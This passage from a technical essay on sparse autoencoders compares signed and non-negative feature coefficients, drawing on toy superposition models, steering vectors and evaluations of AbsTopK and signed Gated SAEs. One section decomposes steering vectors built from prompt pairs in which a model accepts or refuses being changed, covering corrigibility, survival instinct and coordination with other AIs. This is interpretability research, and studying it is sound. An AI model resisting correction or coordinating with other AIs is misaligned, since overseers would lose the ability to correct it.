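| 1.5 and 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |

Both rows have the same differences between classes, and the softmax function that turns the network's scores into probabilities depends only on those differences. Adding 0.5 to all of a prototype's weights therefore removed the negative reasoning from the explanation without changing the network's predictions. A negative weight matters only when a prototype is stronger evidence against some of the other classes than against the rest, as when a crest is strong evidence against "robin" but little evidence either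 way about "sparrow".

The feature-positive effect bears more directly on this dispute than on coefficients. A pigeon that must stop pecking when the dot appears and a student who must avoid the number with a 4 both have to learn, in effect, a negative weight, and both have trouble discovering the rule from examples. Someone who reads a classifier's explanation already has the rule, and "choose the number without a 4" is easy to follow once stated.

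## What language models store in opposite directions

The psychological evidence suggests that people read a negative number easily when both ends of an axis have familiar names. Whether a sign constraint suits a language model therefore depends on what the model stores at the two ends of its directions. A single signed coefficient works well if the ends mean "hot" and "cold", but it joins two unrelated things if they mean "hot" and "legal text". Researchers have built directions whose ends are opposites, and small artificial networks learn directions whose ends are unrelated.

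### Directions built from pairs of words

A language model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and it has a fixed output vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use these vectors to define the direction of a concept. They collect pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, and subtract one output vector from the other. If "male to female" has a direction, then γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) should point the same way. Subtracting in the other order reverses the sign and gives the direction for "female to male".

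Suppose the next word must be either "king" or "queen". The log odds of "queen" are then

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

A value of 2 gives "queen" a probability of 88 percent, a value of −2 gives it 12 percent, and zero means that the two words are equally likely. The zero point is therefore fixed, whereas a learned offset can shift the origin of some features. But zero doesn't mean that a concept is absent. A soup recipe also has a value on this axis, although neither word is likely to come next, and a reader can't tell from the number alone that the axis is irrelevant to soup.

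Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb endings, small to big, country to capital, and four pairs of languages. For each word pair, they measured how closely the difference between the two words' vectors matched the average difference for the other pairs in the same concept. The pairs matched much better than random word pairs for 26 of the concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

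Random passages from French Wikipedia also had negative values along the French-to-Spanish direction, while Spanish ones had positive values. Adding a male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

These results are good evidence for consistent directions between paired words, but most of the pairs, such as France and Paris, are not opposites. The list also includes French to German, German to Spanish and French to Spanish. For a word with a translation in all three languages, the first two differences add up to the third, so the three signed axes cover only two dimensions. Three features called "French", "German" and "Spanish" might be easier to follow. French is the negative end of French to Spanish but the positive end of English to French, so a language's sign depends on which language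 the researcher subtracts.

Many concepts have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal, and extends the original theory to cover such concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the original theory is also limited to the final layer, just before the model scores the next word, whereas researchers usually look for features in earlier layers.

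The two papers also make less secure claims about the angles between different concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch found that unrelated concepts lie at nearly right angles when angles are measured in a way derived from the vocabulary. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. This objection doesn't affect the finding that king–queen and man–woman differences point the same way.

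### Subtraction always gives two ends

Steering vectors apply the same idea to the middle layers. Researchers often build one by taking the mean activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the mean on matching prompts that don't (difference-in-means). Adding the vector to the activations usually strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. So it seems natural to treat the behaviour as a single feature whose coefficient can be positive or negative.

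However, subtracting one concept's activation from another's gives a direction with two ends, no matter how the model stores the concepts. Suppose happy texts have the activation (1, 0) and sad texts have (0, 1), so the two concepts are at right angles. Happy minus sad is (1, −1). Along this direction, happy texts have a value of 1, sad texts have −1, and neutral texts at (0, 0) have 0. The result looks like a signed axis, although the model stores happiness and sadness as two separate positive features.

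A contrast direction can separate two concepts, and even steer a model toward either one, without showing that the concepts have opposite directions. Researchers have to find each concept's direction separately and compare the two to test whether they are opposite.

### Two features in one dimension

A network may also put things in opposite directions simply to save space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. They call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In their artificial data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wx and rebuilds the features as

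x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b contains one offset per feature.

In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in one number. It can do so by placing them in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no offset. The stored number is then x₁ − x₂. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h):

| Features | Stored number | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
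|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.72 |

When only one feature is active, its interference with the other is negative, and ReLU sets that interference to zero. Without ReLU, the first row would have an error of 0.64. ReLU wouldn't help if both features pointed the same way, because the first row would give (0.8, 0.8), and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The method fails only when both features are active at once.

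Whether it is worth storing two features in opposite directions depends on how often both are active at once. Suppose the features are independent and equally important, and each is active with probability p. Storing them in opposite directions gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing one perfectly and always guessing the average of the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, the error is 0.0008 with opposite directions and 0.016 with the alternative, which is about nineteen times as large. Opposite directions lose their advantage once p passes 4/7, or about 57 percent. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly from storing one feature to storing both in opposite directions as the features become sparser.

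This calculation doesn't require the two features to be related. Elhage and colleagues point out that most words in a text neither refer to Martin Luther King nor belong to a clause about music. If a network stored these two features in opposite directions, a single signed feature would run from Martin Luther King to music, and a reader would have to treat less music as more Martin Luther King. Two non-negative coefficients would keep the subjects separate and match how the toy network recovers the features. This is the best theoretical argument for a sign constraint in networks, and it doesn't depend on features being parts.

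Larger toy networks also learned antipodal pairs, but not at every level of sparsity. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When trained on dense data, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90 percent, it arranged all five as a pentagon, which has no antipodal pairs. Neighbouring features were then 72 degrees apart and interfered positively, so the network learned negative offsets that push small errors below zero.

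The researchers then made some features depend on each other. When two features were never active together, the network placed them in opposite directions. Hot and cold might be such a pair, if texts rarely describe the same thing as both, and so might Korean text and Python code. Features that were always active together ended up at right angles if there was room, and otherwise side by side. The arrangement depended on how often features occurred together, regardless of their meaning. If texts tend to mention hot and cold in the same passages, the toy results suggest that a model would not store them in opposite directions.

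The toy data contain no feature with negative values, so these experiments can show what happens if a language model's features are non-negative, but not whether they are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) calls the setup the standard theoretical model of superposition, but notes that researchers can't measure superposition exactly in real models because they don't know the true features. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

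### What a sparse autoencoder makes of a steering vector

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried to decompose contrast vectors from a real model into features with non-negative coefficients. They took steering vectors from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and used an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same model family. This SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 173 are active on average.

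Their main example was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. The data set has 340 pairs of prompts, 290 for building the steering vector and 50 for testing it. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answers. In one question, the model is told that it will be made less helpful to users who don't pay, and the two answers accept or refuse the change. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. The researchers chose layer 14 because steering had the strongest effect there.

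The SAE gave the corrigibility vector almost the same explanation as a vector of zeros:

| | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest latent | 4888, at 95.04 | 4888, at 89.06 |
| Second strongest latent | 15603, at 36.34 | 15603, at 35.94 |

The steering vector is unlike the inputs the SAE was trained to handle. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so the encoder's fixed offset for each latent largely determines the result. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because the vector also lacks a component that ordinary activations share, whatever the text. This component is strongly negative along latent 4888, and the encoder's offset of 86.20 cancels it. Subtracting one prompt's activation from another's removes the component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the offset.

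Latents 4888 and 15603 also came first and second for all six other behaviours tested, including sycophancy and refusal. This failure is separate from the sign constraint, because an SAE with signed coefficients could fail in the same way if it had a similar offset.

The second problem does concern the sign. If a latent is more active on the refusing prompts than on the accepting ones, the steering vector should contain a negative amount of it, but the SAE can only report zero. To estimate how often this happens, Mayne and colleagues ran the SAE on the two kinds of prompt separately and compared the results. Among the latents that were active on either kind, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative prompts. For each behaviour, the researchers also counted the negative differences among the 100 latents with the largest average differences:

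| Behaviour | Negative among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 58 |
| Sycophancy | 56 |
| Hallucination | 55 |
| Short-sighted choice of rewards | 51 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 50 |
| Refusal | 47 |
| Survival instinct | 44 |

The result shows that a non-negative description of a steering vector omits a large part of it, but not that the model has signed features. Every latent had a coefficient of zero or more on every prompt, and the negative numbers came from the subtraction. We would also expect a share near one half from two well-matched sets of prompts, since swapping the sets would make every negative difference positive. Mayne and colleagues call the comparison indicative and don't treat it as the vector's true decomposition. They didn't test how much each of these latents contributes to steering.

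One pair of latents shows how the non-negativity constraint can produce a misleading explanation. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt. But the two directions have a cosine of −0.82, so a vector that points away from 14004 also points towards 3517. The SAE assigned 14004 a coefficient of zero and 3517 a positive one. A reader would conclude that corrigibility involves a concept that hardly appeared in any of the prompts.

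Allowing negative coefficients would not fully remove the ambiguity, because the effect of a steering vector depends on the activation it changes. In the toy network, subtracting 0.5 from a stored value of 0.8 leaves 0.3, which weakens the first feature, but subtracting it from zero gives −0.5, which turns on the second. Mayne and colleagues suggest the same steering vector may likewise need different interpretations in different texts.

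They propose decomposing the activations for each prompt first, then subtracting the coefficients. The SAE would then receive only ordinary activations, and the difference between coefficients could have either sign. This keeps the coefficients for each text non-negative and uses negative numbers only to compare texts. They left testing this to future work.

### Opposite meanings in Gemma Scope

If a model stored opposites as antipodal pairs, the SAE atoms for "happy" and "sad" should point in opposite directions. In a small, informal analysis, researchers looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They searched the published descriptions of latents for 20 pairs with opposite meanings. If several latents matched a word, they tried every combination. They calculated the cosine between the two directions, in both the encoder and the decoder, and compared the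 results with those of 20 random pairs.

On average, opposites were about as far apart as random pairs, with a few exceptions. As a check, the researchers compared each latent's encoder direction with its own decoder direction and found average cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.76, so the method could detect a strong relationship.

They also searched the whole dictionary for the most nearly opposite pairs of atoms. At layer 10, the most opposed pair had a cosine of −0.99. One latent was described as "Great" in phrases and titles, and the other as questions and conversions involving measurements. Another pair, at −0.96, combined sports injuries with celestial bodies. At layer 20, a latent for the beginning of a text was opposite one for technical jargon. We would expect unrelated pairs like these from the results on toy networks.

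Some of the atoms' descriptions are probably wrong or incomplete. Atoms that point in nearly the same direction should have similar effects on the model, but many of the most nearly parallel pairs listed have descriptions that seem just as unrelated as those of the antipodal pairs. At layer 10, for example, "weather and outdoor conditions" and "scientific terminology" have a cosine of 0.92. Unreliable descriptions may also obscure real opposites among the antipodal pairs. The sample is also small, with twenty antipodal pairs and twenty random pairs from dictionaries with thousands of latents.

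A cosine near zero is weak evidence about how two concepts are related in the model. Park, Choe and Veitch show that stretching the final layer's space and adjusting the output vectors to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Stretching changes most angles, although exact opposites remain opposite.

A steering test in the same analysis avoids this problem by comparing how the directions affect the model's replies. The researchers asked the model "How are you?", added or subtracted the layer-20 atoms for "happy" and "sad", and had GPT-4o classify 20 replies for each setting.

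| Change to the activations | Happy replies | Sad replies | No effect | Mixed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "happy" | 7 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Add "sad" | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Subtract "happy" | 3 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Subtract "sad" | 3 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Subtract "happy" and add "sad" | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Subtracting "happy" produced two sad replies, while adding "sad" produced eight. The two changes should have had similar effects if happiness and sadness were two ends of one axis, so this result supports two separate features, at least for these two atoms and this one question. Doing both at once produced twelve sad replies, so subtracting "happy" may still strengthen the effect when the model is already being steered towards sadness, but with 20 replies the difference between eight and twelve could be chance.

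### Days of the week

Some concepts don't fit on a single axis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for structure that needs more than one dimension. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in calendar order.

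Put Monday at an angle of 0 on a circle of radius 1, with the other days at equal steps of about 51 degrees. One signed coefficient records only the position along a line through the circle:

| Day | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
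| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Horizontal position alone doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday or Thursday from Friday. A single non-negative coefficient loses even more information because it also sets every negative position to zero. Two signed coefficients locate every day, but neither axis has an obvious name. Opposite points on the circle also aren't opposites in meaning. For example, the point opposite Monday falls between Thursday and Friday, and on a circle of months, July is opposite January.

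Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

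Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A continuous circle is irreducible. Seven separate points, one for each day of the week, are a less convincing case because a text usually names one day at a time. The researchers therefore looked for activations between the days and found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Monday.

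Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested activations between those for the days more thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In Llama, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but stating the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

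For sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations lay near the line from the centre of the ring to one of the two days, rather than in the gap between them. As the sentence became less certain, the activations moved inwards along that line, which Gupta and colleagues call a spoke. They also examined 32,799 short excerpts from web pages. After they removed the shift that the surrounding text gives to all seven days equally, the activations formed seven clusters.

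These findings fit a description with seven non-negative features, one for each day, whose coefficients fall as the text becomes less certain. An SAE can provide that description, although it uses seven atoms to represent positions that two signed coordinates could specify. However, the shared shift has to be removed first, because the spokes start at the centre of the ring and not at the origin of the activations. Engels and colleagues describe the shape as more like a cone than a flat circle. On a cone, two points on opposite sides of the ring might be (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Their cosine is 0.6, so an SAE that measured from the origin would find two fairly similar directions.

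The evidence for separate spokes is strong only for weekdays, which are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. They also caution that day names account for much of the step-like pattern in the output, although some of the pattern remained when they excluded those words.

In the same experiments, a direction outside the ring did work both ways. It was built from the difference between "late" and "early". In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation one way along this direction made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, and moving it the other way made it 1.1 hours later. Time of day has meaningful values between early and late, so a signed coefficient describes it naturally. But reversing "late minus early" also adds "early", so two separate non-negative features could have produced the same result.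 Subtracting a direction for "late" alone would distinguish the two explanations, as in the test with "happy" and "sad".

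## Sparse autoencoders with and without negative coefficients

Language models may represent some pairs of opposites on a single axis, but they represent others with separate directions, so no one sign rule fits every feature. Most SAEs nevertheless require non-negative coefficients, and these SAEs did well in early comparisons with other methods. Since 2025, researchers have also trained SAEs that allow negative coefficients, so they can now compare the two kinds on the same activations.

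### Early results for non-negative SAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model and compared their features with the directions found by PCA and ICA. A language model described each feature, and the feature's score was how well that description predicted its activity. The SAE features scored higher. PCA and ICA allow negative coefficients, but they also produce dense codes and can't find more directions than the activations have dimensions. Because the methods differed in more than sign, we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

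*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, called shrinkage, in which a penalty on the total size of the coefficients makes every active coefficient too small. Suppose a latent's correct coefficient is 1 and the penalty is 1 per unit. The SAE then minimizes (1 − f)² + f, where f is the coefficient it produces, and the best value of f is 0.5. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines whether a latent is active, another sets the size of its coefficient, and the penalty applies only to the first. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction.

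Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had five raters judge 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judge 192 from Gemma 7B, half from ordinary SAEs and half from Gated ones. The raters did not know which SAE each latent came from. They looked for an explanation of each latent's behaviour, especially on the texts that activated it most, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of latent are at least comparable in interpretability.

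These blinded ratings are better evidence of how easy features are to understand than researchers' impressions of their own features. But both kinds of SAE had non-negative coefficients, so we can't tell from the ratings whether non-negativity helped.

### Deriving the sign rule, then dropping it

In *AbsTopK*, Xudong Zhu, Mohammad Mahdi Khalili and Zhihui Zhu of Ohio State University show that the usual SAE encoders combine a sparsity rule with a separate sign rule. They start from sparse coding with a known dictionary D and offset b. For an activation x, the task is to find the code z that minimizes

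½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z),

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes and λ sets its strength.

The proximal gradient method solves such problems in repeated steps, each with two parts. It first moves the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, which gives a provisional code u. It then replaces u with the code v that minimizes

½‖v − u‖² + λR(v).

This second part, the proximal step, keeps v close to u while lowering the penalty. If the method starts from a code of zeros with a step size of 1, the first provisional code is u = Dᵀ(x − b). Each entry of u is the dot product of one atom with the centred activation. An SAE encoder performs this calculation once, with a learned matrix and offset in place of Dᵀ and −Dᵀb.

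The penalty then determines the activation function. Suppose R is the sum of the coefficients, none of which may be negative. Each coefficient v must minimize ½(v − u)² + λv without going below zero. The best value is u − λ, or zero if u is smaller than λ, which is ReLU with its threshold shifted to λ.

Suppose instead that R counts the nonzero coefficients. Setting v to zero costs ½u², while keeping v = u costs λ, so it pays to keep u only if u is at least √(2λ). The result is JumpReLU, which leaves large values unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A fixed limit of k nonzero coefficients gives TopK. In each case, dropping the sign rule gives a signed version:

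| Sparsity rule | No negative coefficients | Either sign |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ on total size | ReLU: subtract λ, and set negative results to 0 | Soft threshold: move each value towards 0 by λ, stopping at 0 |
| Penalty λ for each nonzero coefficient | JumpReLU: keep values of at least √(2λ) | Keep values whose size, ignoring sign, is at least √(2λ) |
| At most k nonzero coefficients | TopK: keep the k largest values, if positive | AbsTopK: keep the k values largest in size, ignoring sign |

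The signed versions also produce exact zeros, so an SAE doesn't need the sign rule to be sparse.

Here is how TopK and AbsTopK treat a short vector with k = 2:

u = (3, −4, 1, −0.5, 2).

TopK keeps the two largest values and returns (3, 0, 0, 0, 2). AbsTopK keeps the two values largest in absolute value and returns (3, −4, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance from u is 17.25 for TopK and 5.25 for AbsTopK, because TopK discards the −4.

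If a non-negative SAE's dictionary also contains the negative of every atom, u gains the entries (−3, 4, −1, 0.5, −2). TopK then keeps the 3 and the 4 and gives the same reconstruction as AbsTopK. AbsTopK's advantage in this example is therefore a smaller dictionary, so a fair test of reconstruction would also include a TopK SAE with twice as many latents.

### AbsTopK on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Every SAE had 16 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. For TopK and AbsTopK, k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, ranging from 51 for Pythia to 256 for Qwen.

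AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other two. Replacing the language model's activations with its reconstructions also did less harm to the model's predictions. We would expect this at equal width, because every non-negative code is also an allowed signed code, so removing the sign rule can't make the best possible fit worse. Zhu and colleagues did not compare AbsTopK with a wider TopK SAE.

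When Wieciech and colleagues later ran AbsTopK in their own code, it did not always give the best reconstruction. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, with about 64 active latents, it had an R² of 0.666, compared with 0.711 for a non-negative Gated SAE of the same width (R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures). The two SAEs also have different encoders, and the Gated SAE can use more latents for some tokens than for others. In this case, such design choices outweighed any benefit from allowing negative coefficients.

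The abstract of *AbsTopK* counts seven probing and steering tasks, but the table of results covers six, all from a public benchmark called SAEBench. These are the average scores over the eight combinations of model and layer, with higher scores being better:

| Task | What a good SAE does | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Removes hazardous biology knowledge but little else | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
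| Absorption | Has general latents that don't miss cases which another latent has taken over | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue such as gender | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Disrupts the classifier for one class without disrupting the others | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| RAVEL | Changes one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, but not the rest | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
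| Sparse probing | Lets a classifier work from a few latents | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

AbsTopK had the highest score outright in 40 of the 48 comparisons. Most of its leads are small, and the table has no error bars. The largest leads are on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, where researchers delete selected latents and measure what a classifier can still do. Deleting one signed gender latent removes both "male" and "female", while a non-negative SAE may need two latents deleted for the same effect. AbsTopK could therefore do better on these tasks without having more readable latents. Wieciech and colleagues left both tests out of their own evaluation because a 2026 audit had cast doubt on their reliability.

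In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues steered Qwen and Gemma towards safer replies. HarmBench measures how a model handles harmful requests, with higher scores here meaning safer behaviour. MMLU is a broad exam that shows whether steering has damaged the model's general abilities. Difference-in-means, unlike the SAEs, needs labelled examples of the concept:

| HarmBench / MMLU | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
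|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

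AbsTopK beat both non-negative SAEs on both measures in every row. The difference is clearest in Gemma's MMLU scores, which fell by about one point with AbsTopK and by three to four with the non-negative SAEs. Difference-in-means was slightly safer in three of the four rows, while AbsTopK kept slightly more general ability in three and tied in the fourth.

However, steering in both directions doesn't require a signed SAE. Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers can also suppress a concept by manually setting a conventional SAE's latent to a negative value. The steering results are evidence that AbsTopK learned useful directions, but they don't show whether people find its negative coefficients easy to understand.

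Zhu and colleagues also write in the abstract that AbsTopK "enhances interpretability", but nobody rated its features. They skipped SAEBench's automated interpretability score because other researchers had questioned its reliability. Their evidence is therefore the probing and steering results, plus a case study using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman". One latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A person could easily name that latent, but one example doesn't show how many others are as easy to name.

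### A latent with a threshold on each side

Wieciech and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, combined signed coefficients with the Gated SAE. Each latent in their Sign-Aware Gated SAE first computes a projection t = d · (x − b), where d is the latent's direction and b is the offset. It then computes a gate value, αt + β, with learned numbers α and β. The gate value has an upper threshold δ⁺ and a lower threshold −δ⁻:

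- Above δ⁺, the latent has a positive coefficient.
- Below −δ⁻, the latent has a negative coefficient.
- Between the thresholds, the coefficient is zero.

The thresholds determine whether the latent is active, and a separate calculation sets its size from t. For example, if α is 1, β is 0, both thresholds are 1 and t is not rescaled, projections of 2, 0.4 and −3 give coefficients of 2, 0 and −3. A soft threshold of 1 would give 1, 0 and −2, the shrinkage that the Gated SAE was designed to avoid.

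Letting the two thresholds differ doesn't expand what the latent can represent. For example, thresholds of 3 and 1 are equivalent to a single threshold of 2 with β lowered by 1. Wieciech and colleagues therefore recommend a simpler version with one threshold and one scale for both sides, which reconstructed activations at least as well.

The case for this design is efficiency. Merging each pair of exactly opposite features into one latent multiplies the width by 1 − p/2, where p is the share of features in such pairs. Each signed latent needs three extra numbers, which is few compared with the 2,048 in its direction, so the signed SAE stores fewer numbers once about 0.3 percent of the features are in pairs. The width halves only when p = 1, meaning that every feature has an exact opposite.

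### Half the width on two language models

Wieciech and colleagues nevertheless tested signed SAEs with half as many latents as non-negative ones. They used activations from the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at three sites in each model: the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, which carries information between layers. At each site, they compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to non-negative Gated SAEs with 32,768 and 16,384 latents. They trained each SAE from three random starts and compared the results at about 64 active latents per token.

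The first two columns of results give the signed SAE's R² minus the Gated SAE's. The last two are estimates of how many latents ever became active, calculated from the reported shares of dead latents.

| Model and site | R² difference, Gated twice as wide | R² difference, Gated equally wide | Live latents, signed (16,384) | Live latents, Gated (32,768) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | +0.017 | 16,400 | 8,600 |
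| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | 7,000 | 2,600 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | 16,400 | 15,000 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | +0.013 | 16,400 | 5,900 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.006 | 11,100 | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | 13,800 | 14,200 |

The signed SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as a Gated SAE twice its width, and slightly better on the MLP outputs. However, the larger Gated SAEs had so many dead latents that the signed SAE had more live ones at five of the six sites. On Pythia's MLP output, doubling the Gated SAE's width added almost no live latents. The similar reconstruction therefore does not mean that most features came in opposite pairs.

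Signed latents may die less often because they can become useful with either a positive or a negative coefficient. But with 64 active latents, about half of AbsTopK's signed latents were still dead on Pythia's attention output.

The two SAEs compared at equal width differ in little besides whether coefficients can be negative, since both use gates and the same kind of encoder. Allowing negative coefficients improved reconstruction on the MLP outputs, made almost no difference on the residual streams and slightly worsened it on the attention outputs. The small losses must come from training or other differences between the designs, because requiring non-negative coefficients can't improve the best possible fit. Wieciech and colleagues tuned the signed SAE's initial thresholds separately for different sites.

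Training the thresholds also made the signed SAE unstable at one site, SmolLM3's residual stream. The full-width version's R² fell to about zero there, while the other SAEs stayed at 0.99 or above. The collapse usually began within a few steps of when threshold training started. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents during training prevented the collapse, and the half-width SAE in the table used this setting.

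### Opposite pairs in artificial data

In one test of whether signed latents recover pairs known to exist, Wieciech and colleagues generated artificial data from 128 signed axes in 512 dimensions, with each axis active 5 percent of the time. A signed SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.009963, almost the same as the 0.009956 of a Gated SAE with 256 latents. A Gated SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.012981. This confirms the expectation that a signed SAE needs about half as many latents when the data consist of signed axes.

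The signed SAE did worse in a second test. The researchers placed 16 pairs of opposite features in a plane and gave the SAE one latent for each pair. They counted a pair as recovered if a single latent lay close to its axis and had the correct sign for both features. When two or more pairs were active at once, the SAE recovered fewer than 5 percent of the pairs.

Some information about the signs survived. The best latent for each pair still had a correlation of about 0.55 with the true coefficient but no longer matched that pair cleanly. The test is harsher than a typical layer in one respect, because it packs sixteen axes into two dimensions. But a real layer also has many features active at once, and Wieciech and colleagues don't claim that one latent will match one pair there.

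### Whether the two ends have opposite meanings

In real activations, a latent may take both signs without its positive and negative values representing opposites. Wieciech and colleagues tested this by auditing 150 latents that were active with both signs, 25 from each of the six half-width signed SAEs.

For each latent, the researchers collected 12 short passages that activated its positive end and 12 that activated its negative end. Each set had eight of the strongest examples and four random ones, with the activating word highlighted but no coefficients shown. Two advanced language models judged the passages independently, with no information about which method or sign they came from. Each model described both ends, then classified them as opposites, related but not opposite, unrelated, or impossible to classify.

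The audit also included these controls:

- 30 random pairings of ends from different latents
- 30 signed latents from AbsTopK
- 30 pairs of latents from non-negative Gated SAEs with nearly opposite directions
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same end of one latent
- 10 test items with known answers

The judges classified only 2 of the 135 signed latents with a consensus verdict as opposites, or 1.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 4.7. They found no opposites among the random pairings. The share of unrelated ends was also about the same for every method:

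| Source of the two ends | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE | 64% |
| AbsTopK | 59% |
| Nearly opposite pairs from Gated SAEs | 63% |
| Random pairings | 65% |

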